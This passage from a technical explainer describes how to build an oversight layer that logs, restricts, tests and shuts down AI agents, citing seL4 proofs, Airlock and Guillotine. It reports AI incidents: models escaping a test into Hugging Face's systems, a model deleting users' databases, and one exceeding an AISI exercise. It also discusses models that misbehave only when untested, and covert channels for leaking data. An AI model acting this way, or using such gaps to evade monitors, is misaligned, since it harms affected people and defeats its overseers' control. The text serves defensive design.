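A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, in such a way that nobody can practically find a second text with the same string. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each record depends on the one before. If rₙ is the nth record and H is the hash function,

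hₙ = H(rₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose the assistant's log has three records: the page-reading model downloads a paper, the code runner reads a data table, and the mail sender sends the digest. If someone deletes the second record, the third no longer matches its hash, because h₃ depended on h₂.

The chain alone doesn't protect against someone who controls the whole log. They can delete the second record and recalculate every hash after it, or cut off the end of the log and leave a shorter but valid chain. Either change is detectable only if someone else has kept the original h₃. A safe design therefore sends the hashes to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones, and which neither the component nor its supervisor controls.

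### Airlock's outside ledger

Airlock runs the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The supervisor's machine logs the policies in force, the decision on each file request, the connections that the agent opens, and the connections that actually leave the machine. To limit the log's size, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record, but records every creation, renaming and deletion separately.

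1. The logging service numbers each record and chains it to the previous one.
2. It groups the records into windows, which last two seconds by default, and calculates one hash for the whole window.
3. It sends this hash to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service from Microsoft, with as many of the records as fit into 8 kilobytes.
4. The ledger returns a signed receipt, which the logging service stores.

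The service sends a record every ten seconds even when the agent is idle, so an investigator who finds a long gap in the records knows that logging has stopped.

A new encrypted web connection has to wait until its record is in the ledger, because nobody can undo a connection. Abdollahi and colleagues measured an average wait of 259 milliseconds. Their test tasks opened 14.6 such connections on average, so the waits added 3.8 seconds per task. File requests don't wait, and recording them took about 0.07 seconds per task. Overall, the average task took 95.0 seconds instead of 91.4, an increase of 4%.

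The design also covers the case in which an attacker later takes over the supervisor's machine.

| Evidence or protection | After the attacker controls the supervisor |
|---|---|
| Records already in the outside ledger | They survive unchanged. |
| Earlier records that didn't fit into a ledger entry | The attacker can delete the local copies, but the ledger still shows how many there were. |
| Encrypted web connections opened before the takeover | All of them are on record, because each one waited. |
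| File requests, unencrypted web requests and address lookups from the last few seconds | The attacker can erase them before they reach the ledger. |
| Records written after the takeover | They are worthless as evidence. |
| The policy and the credentials | They no longer have any protection. |

An investigator therefore has to work out when the takeover happened, which the ledger may not show. The guarantees also depend on the ledger service being honest, and the record leaves out incoming traffic.

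### Choosing a response

When the page-reading model downloads the same paper 150 times, the layer has a range of possible responses between ignoring the alarm and shutting everything down.

| Response | What the layer does to the page-reading model | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | Stores every page it receives and every reply it gives | Nothing |
| Throttling | Limits it to one download a minute | The digest may be late |
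| Withdrawing a right | Stops its use of the library login | It can read only free papers |
| Pausing | Halts it and keeps its memory | The digest waits |
| Cutting all connections | Closes every channel to and from it | The task probably fails |
| Powering down | Switches off its machine | Everything on the machine stops, and the contents of working memory disappear |

Withdrawing the library login is probably the best first step, because it stops the repeated downloads from the publisher and lets the rest of the assistant keep working. For a more serious alarm, disconnecting one machine may not be enough. The NIST workshop warned that an agent may still act through other tools and services, so the layer also has to revoke the agent's credentials. Under the October practices, operators should also pause similar agents. If the planning model and the page-reading model are copies of the same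 model, an unexplained fault in one is a reason to examine the other.

Failures may also unfold faster than people can react, as workshop participants warned in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The layer should therefore take the first steps automatically and leave restoring access to people. It also needs a rule for monitor failures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the government document recommends shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering.

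A designer who relies on a provider's monitor should check whether it actually stops the agent. OpenAI offers developers a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. Whether it does so automatically depends on how the developer's software sends its requests. Some requests only produce alerts, and the service doesn't cover an older interface called Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an alert marked as paused doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The developer's own software has to stop sending out actions, keep the records and avoid retrying the job automatically.

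### Guillotine's six levels

Guillotine, the proposed design with separate processors for the model and its hypervisor, extends this sequence to physical destruction.

| Level | What happens | Whether people can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The model works under the normal checks. | Not needed |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or keeps more detailed logs. | Yes |
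| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its processors stay on for examination. | Yes |
| Offline | All processors lose power, and switches physically disconnect the network and power cables. | Yes |
| Decapitation | As for offline, but with damage to the cables. | Only by replacing the cables |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware and its surroundings. | No |

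The hypervisor can raise the isolation level on its own but cannot lower it. Seven human administrators can raise or lower it from a control console. Mickens and colleagues require five votes to lower the level and three to raise it. If the console and a hypervisor processor lose contact, the system goes offline without a vote.

These voting thresholds protect against a model that manipulates administrators. The model would have to win over five of the seven to get its isolation relaxed. It would also need five to prevent a tightening, because any three administrators can impose one. The weakness is that three mistaken administrators can shut the system down or even destroy it, since the rule makes no exception for immolation. An operator could reasonably require more votes for immolation, because once the system is safely offline, there is time to discuss whether to destroy it.

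OpenAI's responses to a real incident fell in the middle of this range. In July 2026, several of its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code. According to a July 28 update (OpenAI, 2026), it also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the incident and removed researchers' access to it. These steps were severe but reversible, and they preserved the model as evidence.

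### When to stop

Suppose that a needless stop costs c, a missed harm costs L, and the probability that the component will cause harm if it continues is p. Continuing has an expected cost of pL. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the stop is needless only if there was no harm to prevent. Stopping is cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)c, which means p > c/(c + L)

With c = 1 and L = 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so the layer should stop the component even when it is almost certainly harmless.

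A designer should therefore weigh the harm done by needless stops against the harm that stopping prevents. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, a monitor that flagged 0.1% of harmless requests raised about 1,000 false alarms and 9.9 real ones. Stopping for every alarm would do about 1,000 units of harm a day and prevent 9.9 × 500 = 4,950, so it would be worthwhile although 99% of the alarms were false. If the monitor flagged 1% of harmless requests, the needless stops would do about 10,000 units of harm, more than the 4,950 prevented.

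Milder responses have lower thresholds because they cost less. If throttling costs 0.1 and prevents the harm completely, its threshold is 0.1/500.1, or about 0.02%. But throttling often only reduces the harm. If it prevented a tenth of the expected harm, the benefit would fall from 500 to 50 and the threshold would rise to 0.1/50.1, or about 0.2% again.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, and small ones are hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate of harm is below 0.2%, somebody would have to examine about 1,500 similar alarms and find no harm in any of them. If a monitor reports 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, the rule lets the component continue at an expected loss of 5, when stopping it would have meant a loss of about 1. L is often a guess too, and for the worst harms there may be no sensible figure.

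The formula also assumes that a stop comes in time and does no damage itself. A payment system that halts between taking money from one account and adding it to another leaves the money in neither account. If the threshold is low, an attacker who learned how to trigger alarms could keep the assistant from ever finishing a digest.

### Undoing what can be undone

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's files, and sometimes its memory, at one moment. Rolling back means restoring that copy. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident database, reports that the model deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. Recent snapshots would have limited the loss to the work done since the last one, provided the model didn't have permission to delete them.

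The literature assistant could take a snapshot of its notes before each weekly run. If a run goes wrong, the group restores the notes and loses at most a week's work. The group should keep older snapshots too, because a bad note from March may do no visible harm until June, and every snapshot in between contains it. The log shows when the note was added, so the group can restore the last snapshot taken before then.

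The operating layer has to keep its own state separate from the notes. If restoring the notes also restored last week's policy, the page-reading model could regain a right that an administrator had just withdrawn, and restoring the budget counter would let the planning model spend the same money twice. Airlock's confidential virtual machines don't prevent an attacker from restoring an old copy of the disk. Abdollahi and colleagues have prototyped a link to a file system that detects such a restoration by registering each new state with an outside service.

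Restoring old data doesn't remove the cause of the problem. The October practices recommend rebuilding the model, harness and tools from verified copies, then checking that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting the agent. They also suggest replaying the incident to find out whether the improved controls would have caught it.

Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email. The group can send a correction, but the two outside subscribers will already have read any unpublished results in the digest. OpenAI's monitoring has the same limit because it runs while the agent works, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. OpenAI advises developers to require human approval for consequential actions.

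The broker could hold each digest for an hour before passing it to the mail server, to give the monitor time to catch up. The hold has to be longer than the monitor and a person together need to respond. If the monitor takes up to 5 minutes and a member of the group up to 40, an hour leaves some margin, and the delay doesn't matter for a weekly digest. When an action is urgent or nobody may be watching during the hold, requiring a second person's approval is safer, because the action then can't go ahead just because nobody objected. Either way, the broker must send exactly the message that was held or approved.

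## Testing and proving that the layer works

The October practices recommend checking the controls before restarting an agent after an incident. The same checks make sense before an agent's first run, and Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor provide a plan for them.

| Criterion | Question for the literature assistant | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Always invoked | Does every route to the data tables pass through the broker? | List the routes, including tools, scripts, new processes and sub-agents, and try each one |
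| Tamper-proof | Can a component change the broker, its policy or its log? | List every file, setting and process the broker depends on, and try to change each one with the component's own rights |
| Verifiable | Can anyone show that the broker works in all cases? | Measure the trusted computing base, and prove the parts that are small enough |

A single unchecked route is enough to fail the test, but a clean result is only as good as the list of routes.

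### Comparing agents with operating systems

For *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues used standard operating-system textbooks to list 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, such as files, networking and resource accounting. They then looked for each one's counterpart in the documentation, source code and research literature of current agents. Starting from textbooks let them find protections that agents lack entirely, such as a trusted clock, which a list of known attacks would probably have left out.

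| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | It works essentially as in an operating system, so existing defences carry over | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that doesn't cover every path | 26 |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 |
| Mutated | A counterpart exists, but it behaves too differently for the usual reasoning to apply | 14 |

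These counts add up to 116. Nine of the mechanisms are also labeled "novel" because they raise problems operating systems don't have. One example is the model's tokens (the units of text it processes), a resource that also costs money.

Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system appears protected. Only four of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are protections, and all four work at the boundary between the agent and its host. The totals are a rough guide to risk, because they count a missing debugger the same as a missing privilege boundary. They also describe the inside of the agent. An operating layer outside it can supply some of what is missing, including budgets and a log that the agent can't rewrite.

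It is often unclear from documentation whether code enforces a limit or the prompt only requests it. Thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI therefore tested 25 of the mechanisms. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the harness itself would block an action. In others, GPT-6.1 Sol made the decisions. The results confirmed the earlier verdict for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed it from "missing" to "degraded" for two. Several boundaries failed on at least one path.

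Another 84 verdicts rest only on the researchers' analysis of documentation and design. The researchers estimate that at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did. This estimate is rough because they chose the 25 tested mechanisms for their unclear documentation.

The study also explains why a rule in the prompt can't be a reference monitor. The model may not follow the rule, so the check isn't always invoked. The rule is in the same input as the data it is supposed to control, so it isn't tamper-proof. And its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify.

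Host sandboxes, by contrast, meet all three criteria in the study's table of defences. That rating is generous, because the table counts a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. A sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel still fails Anderson's test of size.

### Jobs that print evidence of their own limits

A conformance test checks whether a system follows its stated rules. GitLab recommends testing its agent sandbox by running a job inside it that prints what the job could and couldn't do. GitLab's rules are easy to get wrong because administrators set a baseline, projects can extend it, and lists of allowed, denied and recommended sites interact.

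The table of reach from the threat model can serve as the specification for the literature assistant. It has five components and 12 pairs of an operation and a resource, which makes 60 combinations. After the division, six should succeed and 54 should fail. A test job in each component's sandbox could try all 12 operations on harmless dummy data and print lines like these for the code runner:

| Attempt | Expected | Observed |
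|---|---|---|
| Read a dummy data table | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the dummy table | Refused | Refused |
| Write in the scratch folder | Allowed | Allowed |
| Contact an unlisted test site | Refused | Refused |

The attempts that should succeed matter too, because if the test site is down, the connection fails with or without a sandbox. The job should therefore first confirm from outside the sandbox that the site responds. Li and colleagues counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted it, and they judged the result from the state of the container instead of the tool's own report. For the assistant, the designer can compare the printed lines with the broker's log.

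The test job must also run under the same conditions as the real work. Whether GitLab's sandbox starts at all depends on the job's image and permissions, so a test in a different image proves little. GitLab reads sandbox settings only from a project's main branch, the official version of its files, so a test of a proposed change to those settings would run under the old rules until someone merged the change. Four destinations, including the GitLab server, are always reachable, so a test that requires every unlisted destination to be blocked would fail even when the sandbox is working correctly.

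Published comparisons can help a designer choose a product. In *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents*, Amiet (2026) compares Nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell for Kudelski Security. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* describes a test of four sandboxes against six kinds of attack, using a fake app with a file of access keys. None blocked everything, but TNG judged each better than no sandbox. Two of the four were TNG's own, so the company had an interest in the result.

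A product's rank in such a comparison may not hold under another company's settings. Pirch and colleagues studied four agents and found that several protections failed in practice and that secure operation required detailed knowledge and careful configuration. A designer should repeat the conformance test on the actual installation after every update.

### What a run of clean tests can show

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so one test of each case is enough. A model that reviews requests may approve an action in one run and refuse it in the next, so the designer has to repeat each test.

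Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
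| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The approximation is poor for very few trials, so the top two rows use the exact equation. Li and colleagues ran each of their real-model tests five times, so they reported only that no exception occurred in five runs, not that a result always holds.

Even a 0.1% failure rate can be too high. If the assistant's components made 10,000 requests a week, 3,000 trials without a failure would still be compatible with ten failures every week.

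The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Repeating 20 tasks 150 times each gives 3,000 runs but reveals little about how the layer would handle a new task. If a trial fails and a developer fixes the cause, the count has to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

### An adversary that chooses its moment

The 3/n bound describes an average over requests like those in the test. An attacker doesn't have to send average requests. Suppose a flaw affects one request in a million. The chance that 3,000 random requests all miss it is

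(1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.7%

Ordinary use would trigger the flaw about once in a million requests, but an attacker who had found it could trigger it every time.

A component can defeat the bound in the same way. Suppose a planning model misbehaves only under a condition that never arises during testing. Its failure rate in the test is zero, so the chance of n clean trials is (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1, however large n is. A safe component would produce the same result, so more trials of this kind can't distinguish the two. The condition could even be that the model isn't being tested, since some models can recognise tests.

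A designer can avoid part of this problem by testing the layer without relying on the model's good behaviour. Li and colleagues, for example, used scripted runs to show that most of the file tools they tested had no check against overwriting changes made by something else in the meantime. With a real model in charge, all 99 valid runs preserved the newer changes, because the model reread the file or only added to it. By the 3/n rule, 99 clean runs suggest a failure rate of at most 3%, but that rate depends on the model's habits because most of the tools had no protection of their own.

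Scripts still test only the actions that somebody thought of. A designer needs a proof to cover every possible request, including the ones an attacker would pick.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

Formal verification means stating precisely what a program must do and proving mathematically that its code does it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step of the proof. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first kernel whose code researchers verified directly was Kit, with about 300 lines of machine language.

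seL4, the kernel that Guillotine's designers point to as a model, has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language. It is a microkernel, which means that it does only a few essential jobs in privileged mode and leaves the rest, such as file systems, to ordinary programs. It controls access through capabilities. Its developers proved three main properties.

**Correct implementation.** A specification defines how the kernel should respond to each system call. The proof shows that

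behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

so the code never does anything the specification rules out. This also excludes crashes.

**Integrity.** A program can't change anything that its rights don't allow it to change.

**Confidentiality.** A program can't learn anything that its rights don't allow it to learn. Suppose two starting states, s and t, are identical except for the contents of the code runner's private tables, and the mail sender has no right to any information from those tables. Then

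what the mail sender observes from s = what it observes from t

Confidentiality is defined by comparing two runs, so it is not a safety property. Schneider showed that a monitor that observes only the current run can enforce only safety properties, so such a monitor can't enforce confidentiality. A proof can establish confidentiality in advance because the proof covers all runs.

Each proof applies to a particular processor type and configuration. For 64-bit Arm processors, Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, proved correct implementation in 2024, integrity in 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. In June 2026 it also proved correct a version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks, but so far only on RISC-V processors. A designer therefore has to check that the proofs cover the exact version and hardware in use.

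The proofs also assume that the processor behaves as their model of it describes, and that devices do not write directly to memory they have no right to use. The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through memory and the kernel's own data, but not information that a program could infer from timing, such as how long an operation takes.

Confidentiality also restricts how components share the processor. Until 2026, developers had to give each isolated group of programs a fixed amount of processor time for as long as the system ran. Version 15.0.0 can switch between several fixed schedules, such as one with longer turns while virtual machines start. In the literature assistant, a fixed schedule could leave the processor idle during the mail sender's turn even if the code runner was waiting.

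Much of an operating layer would remain outside the proof. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* notes that complex parts such as memory management lie outside the verified kernel. The assistant's broker and network software would also need their own tests or proofs. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta argued that every component can behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. For example, if the policy mistakenly gave the mail sender a capability for the data tables, seL4 would correctly let the sender read them.

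### What a proof costs in 2026

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the kernel has roughly 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of C.

AI has begun to take over much of the proof writing. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems. The best earlier result, from GPT-4 on a different selection of theorems, was 27.06%. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a model with automatic proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems it was tested on. Experts who worked with the system spent 71.1% less effort writing proofs on average. In both studies, though, the theorems came from the finished seL4 project, so people had already decided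 what to prove and divided it into manageable parts.

Specialised proof systems may no longer be necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, a whole lemma (an intermediate theorem) and letting it write the complete proof. This worked better than purpose-built methods.

The clearest evidence about operating systems is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), which describes a proof covering all of xv6, a small teaching kernel, down to the bytes of the compiled program. The work took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, including developing a new proof framework, so even a team of ten would have spent less than three person-years on it. Claude Code helped write the proofs, but the researchers planned the work in detail, and their prompts contained about three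 times as much text as the paper.

The xv6 proof shows that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few programs run correctly on it, but it doesn't rule out one process leaking data to another. It therefore doesn't replace everything that seL4 offers, and the gap matters because an operating layer exists to keep components apart.

AI-written proofs have also spread to other widely used software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *AlphaProof Code* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind verified the core cryptographic code of the messaging protocol Signal in four weeks, work that would once have taken expert teams years.

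AI has therefore made proofs much easier to produce for small kernels and broker-sized components. A full proof of Linux would be much harder, because Linux is vastly larger than xv6 or seL4. People still have to decide what to prove. A proof checker can confirm millions of lines that nobody has read, but it can't check whether the specification matches what the designer wanted. In the Signal project, human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. A designer could test a broker's proof in a similar way, by removing a check from the broker and confirming that the proof fails.

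Regulation may give companies another reason to pay for proofs. June Andronick, Proofcraft's chief executive, reported at the seL4 Summit that a draft European standard for operating systems now includes formal verification of correctness, integrity and confidentiality as a way to reduce risk. Without that change, the makers of a verified kernel would still have had to produce weaker evidence to comply.

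### Measuring lost usefulness

A layer that refused every request would pass every security test, so the designer has to run the same tasks with the layer on and off, first without attacks and then with them.

Comparing results task by task makes the measurement more precise. Suppose the literature assistant completes 150 of 200 test jobs with the layer off and 138 with it on. The loss is 12 jobs, or 6 percentage points. If 16 jobs succeeded only with the layer off and four only with it on, the standard error of the loss is

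√(16 + 4 − 12²/200) / 200 ≈ 2.2 percentage points

so the true loss is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Running the two versions on separate sets of 200 jobs would roughly double the uncertainty, because some sets are harder than others. The 16 jobs that the layer prevented also show the designer which rules to examine.

NVIDIA points out that approval requests repeatedly pull developers back to the agent. Besides counting completed jobs, a test should therefore measure the number of approvals per job, the time people spend on them, and any added waiting.

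Designers should also test automatic reviewers on harmless requests. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Codex's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions, and Claude Code's approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. With so few trials, the true refusal rates could be as high as 10% for Codex and 28% for Claude Code, so the figures don't show which reviewer is less disruptive. Both reviewers failed closed when the model behind them gave no usable answer, but only after one to three minutes of retries. A designer should count that delay among the drawbacks of using a model as a reviewer.

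With labels on, SPA stopped all 949 attacks in its test. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with an attack success rate of about 0.3%, close to the 0.4% measured without labels. These figures alone would hardly justify the large drop in completed tasks. The better argument for labels is that they enforce a rule on every flow of data they track, including flows that no attack in the benchmark tried.

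## What the layer cannot stop in a capable system

Even if an operating layer passes every test and has proofs for its most important parts, a component inside it may still do harm. How much harm depends partly on the component's ability, because a more capable AI can do more with each right it holds and is better at finding mistakes in the layer.

### Harm through permitted actions

Airlock guarantees that an agent's file and network requests follow the user's policy, even if the agent controls its whole virtual machine. But Abdollahi and colleagues exclude misuse of authorised remote services from that guarantee, and they don't promise that the agent's answers are correct.

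The literature assistant could do harm without making a forbidden request. If the planning model left out every paper that contradicted the group's own results, the page-reading model would still download papers from listed sites, the mail sender would still write to the right twelve addresses, and the broker would have nothing to refuse. A black-box monitor would probably miss the omission too, because of the semantic gap.

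The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model already had the access it used, so it didn't have to escape from anything.

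The best reply is to grant fewer rights. Let A(P) be the set of actions that policy P allows, and let W(P) be the worst harm a component could do by combining them in any way. Then

if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), then W(P′) ≤ W(P)

This holds for a component of any ability, as long as the layer enforces the policy. A more capable component may find a worse combination of actions, but it can only choose from the permitted ones. But W can't fall below the harm made possible by the rights the job requires. For example, an assistant that sends a digest has to be able to send mail.

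Designers can also limit how much damage a permitted action can do. For example, Claude Cowork can open a user's folder in a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. Anthropic separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do, and calls that damage the blast radius. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents receive more access. In April 2026, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released.

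Such limits work well when harm is roughly proportional to quantity. An agent that can pay out at most €2,000 a week can misdirect no more than that. The limits work less well for information. The mail sender can send only one digest a week, but one convincing false result in it could lead the group to waste a year of work, and a more capable model could make the result more convincing.

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring the tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its testing.

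### Why no program can predict every harm

A designer might want a checker that can determine whether running any given program would harm people, instead of limiting what a component may do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such checker can exist. The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

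1. Assume that a checker called Harm always finishes and always answers correctly.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops. If T runs forever, the program never gets to the harmful part.
4. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether T stops:

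Harm(new program) = yes ⇔ T stops on input I

5. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem generalises the point to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide such a property for all programs. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check.

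Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to harm and to intelligence itself, so people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence (an AI far more able than the best human minds) has arrived. But Fox (2024) finds in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to every trait of a machine, so deciding whether a machine is contained or moral isn't necessarily impossible. The five-step proof doesn't use Rice's theorem, but it assumes that the program can do the harmful act whenever it reaches that line.

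An operating layer is meant to make that assumption false, because a component has to request the act and the broker can refuse. No checker can predict for every script whether it will ever try to contact an unlisted site, but a simple rule can block the connection when the script tries. A sandbox works mostly by this kind of interception, so it mostly doesn't need the perfect prediction that the undecidability result rules out. Prediction still matters for permitted actions, where the broker would have to judge what an allowed request will lead to.

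The results also rule out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as they have for seL4, or restrict components to programs that are easy to analyse. Time limits also help, because a supervisor that stops every job after ten minutes can find out whether a script finishes within that time by running it.

A checker that can't be perfect can still be cautious. Let S be the set of harmless programs and C the set that the checker clears. A cautious checker refuses whatever it can't clear, so C contains only harmless programs. But C can't contain all of them, because the checker would then decide exactly which programs are harmless. In symbols,

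C ⊂ S, with C ≠ S

The checker must refuse infinitely many harmless programs. If it refused only finitely many, somebody could add them to a list of exceptions and have a perfect checker, which is impossible.

How much usefulness this removes depends on the work. The literature assistant's statistics scripts are short and similar, so a cautious checker might clear nearly all of them. SPA's similarly cautious label check rejected about half of the plans it examined. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such restrictions could work for a superintelligence, because people would want to use it on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which would require general programs that take in information about the whole world. This is a strong objection to analysing the AI's code in advance, but a weaker one to using a broker, which can restrict a program's requests without restricting the program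 itself.

### Leaks through what components share

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. He asked how to confine the program while it runs, so that it can't pass the data to anyone but the customer. The code runner puts the research group in the customer's position. Lampson warned that a leak generally leaves no sign.

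Blocking files and network connections closes the obvious routes for passing information but leaves covert channels, which use something that nobody meant for communication, such as timing. These channels exist because programs share resources, and one program's use of a resource can affect what another observes.

The strictest requirement is noninterference, which computer scientists formalised in 1982. It means that secrets make no difference to what an outsider observes, and seL4's confidentiality is one form of it. For every ordinary input x and any two secrets s₁ and s₂,

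observation(x, s₁) = observation(x, s₂)

The definition compares several runs because one run can't show whether the secret made a difference. If the mail sender starts at 9:02, the time might be a coincidence or depend on the private tables. To find out, somebody would have to know when it would have started with different tables. Designers therefore have to prove the property in advance, as seL4's did, instead of relying on a monitor.

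Complete noninterference is also too strict for many useful systems. The assistant's digest for group members contains statistics from the private tables, so the output has to depend on the secret. A weaker version allows only the intended dependence. If f(s) is the set of statistics that the group has agreed to release, then

whenever f(s₁) = f(s₂), observation(x, s₁) = observation(x, s₂)

An observer can then learn the agreed statistics but nothing else about the tables.

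Designers can often slow down a channel they can't close. The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the channel's rate.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 0.001 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| An encryption key | 256 | About 4 minutes | 3 days |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | 24,000 | 7 hours | 9 months |
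| A data table of 1 megabyte | 8 million | 3 months | 250 years |
| A terabyte of data | 8 trillion | About 250,000 years | 250 million years |

A slow channel is therefore little threat to a very large model's weights, which can take up about a terabyte, but a serious threat to keys. It is better to keep small secrets out of the component altogether, as a broker does with passwords. Replacing a key every day would also help against a channel that needs three days to leak it. Neither measure protects the answer to a question such as "Did the experiment work?", because the component may need to know the answer and a single bit is enough to reveal it.

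Permitted messages can carry hidden information too. If a component can send only one of n fixed replies, each reply carries at most log₂ n bits, apart from what its timing reveals. A mail sender that replies only "sent" or "failed" therefore leaks at most one bit per reply, and at one reply a week, a 256-bit key would take almost five years to leak. A free-text digest has no comparable limit, because the same facts can be worded in very many ways.

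Stronger isolation removes some channels. Guillotine's model and hypervisor would have separate processor cores and caches, so neither could learn from the other's use of them. Airlock removes the memory an agent would otherwise share with its host, but Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that timing and competition for shared hardware could still carry information. Removing all sharing would make the machines much less efficient.

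### Flaws in the trusted computing base

Every guarantee so far assumes that the layer's own code and hardware work correctly. Capable models have broken out of ordinary virtual machines in tests. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) relays a warning from the company Trail of Bits that a standard virtual machine can't contain a current agent with strong hacking skills, because it exposes too much software to attack.

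The size of the trusted code is a large part of the problem. Suppose trusted code has one exploitable flaw per 100,000 lines. A base of 10 million lines would then have about 100 flaws. If its developers found and fixed 90 of them, ten would remain, and a component needs only one to escape the sandbox. A base of 10,000 lines would have 0.1 flaws on average, and so about a 90% chance of having none.

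Large trusted computing bases were tolerable partly because few people had the skill and time to find new flaws in them, but AI is making the search cheaper. AISI built a hardened imitation of a company's network without deliberately planting a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

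That network wasn't a sandbox for AI, and the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms, and a fault in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, designers can no longer assume that a flaw will stay unknown because it is hard to find. Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws first, which helps most when the base is small enough to search thoroughly.

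Designers can respond by making the trusted base smaller, proving its code correct, or running it on separate hardware. seL4 shows that a small kernel can be proved correct, though the proof assumes that the processor behaves as expected. Mickens and colleagues propose giving the hypervisor its own processors, with physical safeguards in case the hardware and software fail.

### Layers that fail together

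Adding layers is another way to cope with flaws, since a component then has to get past all of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the benefit with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

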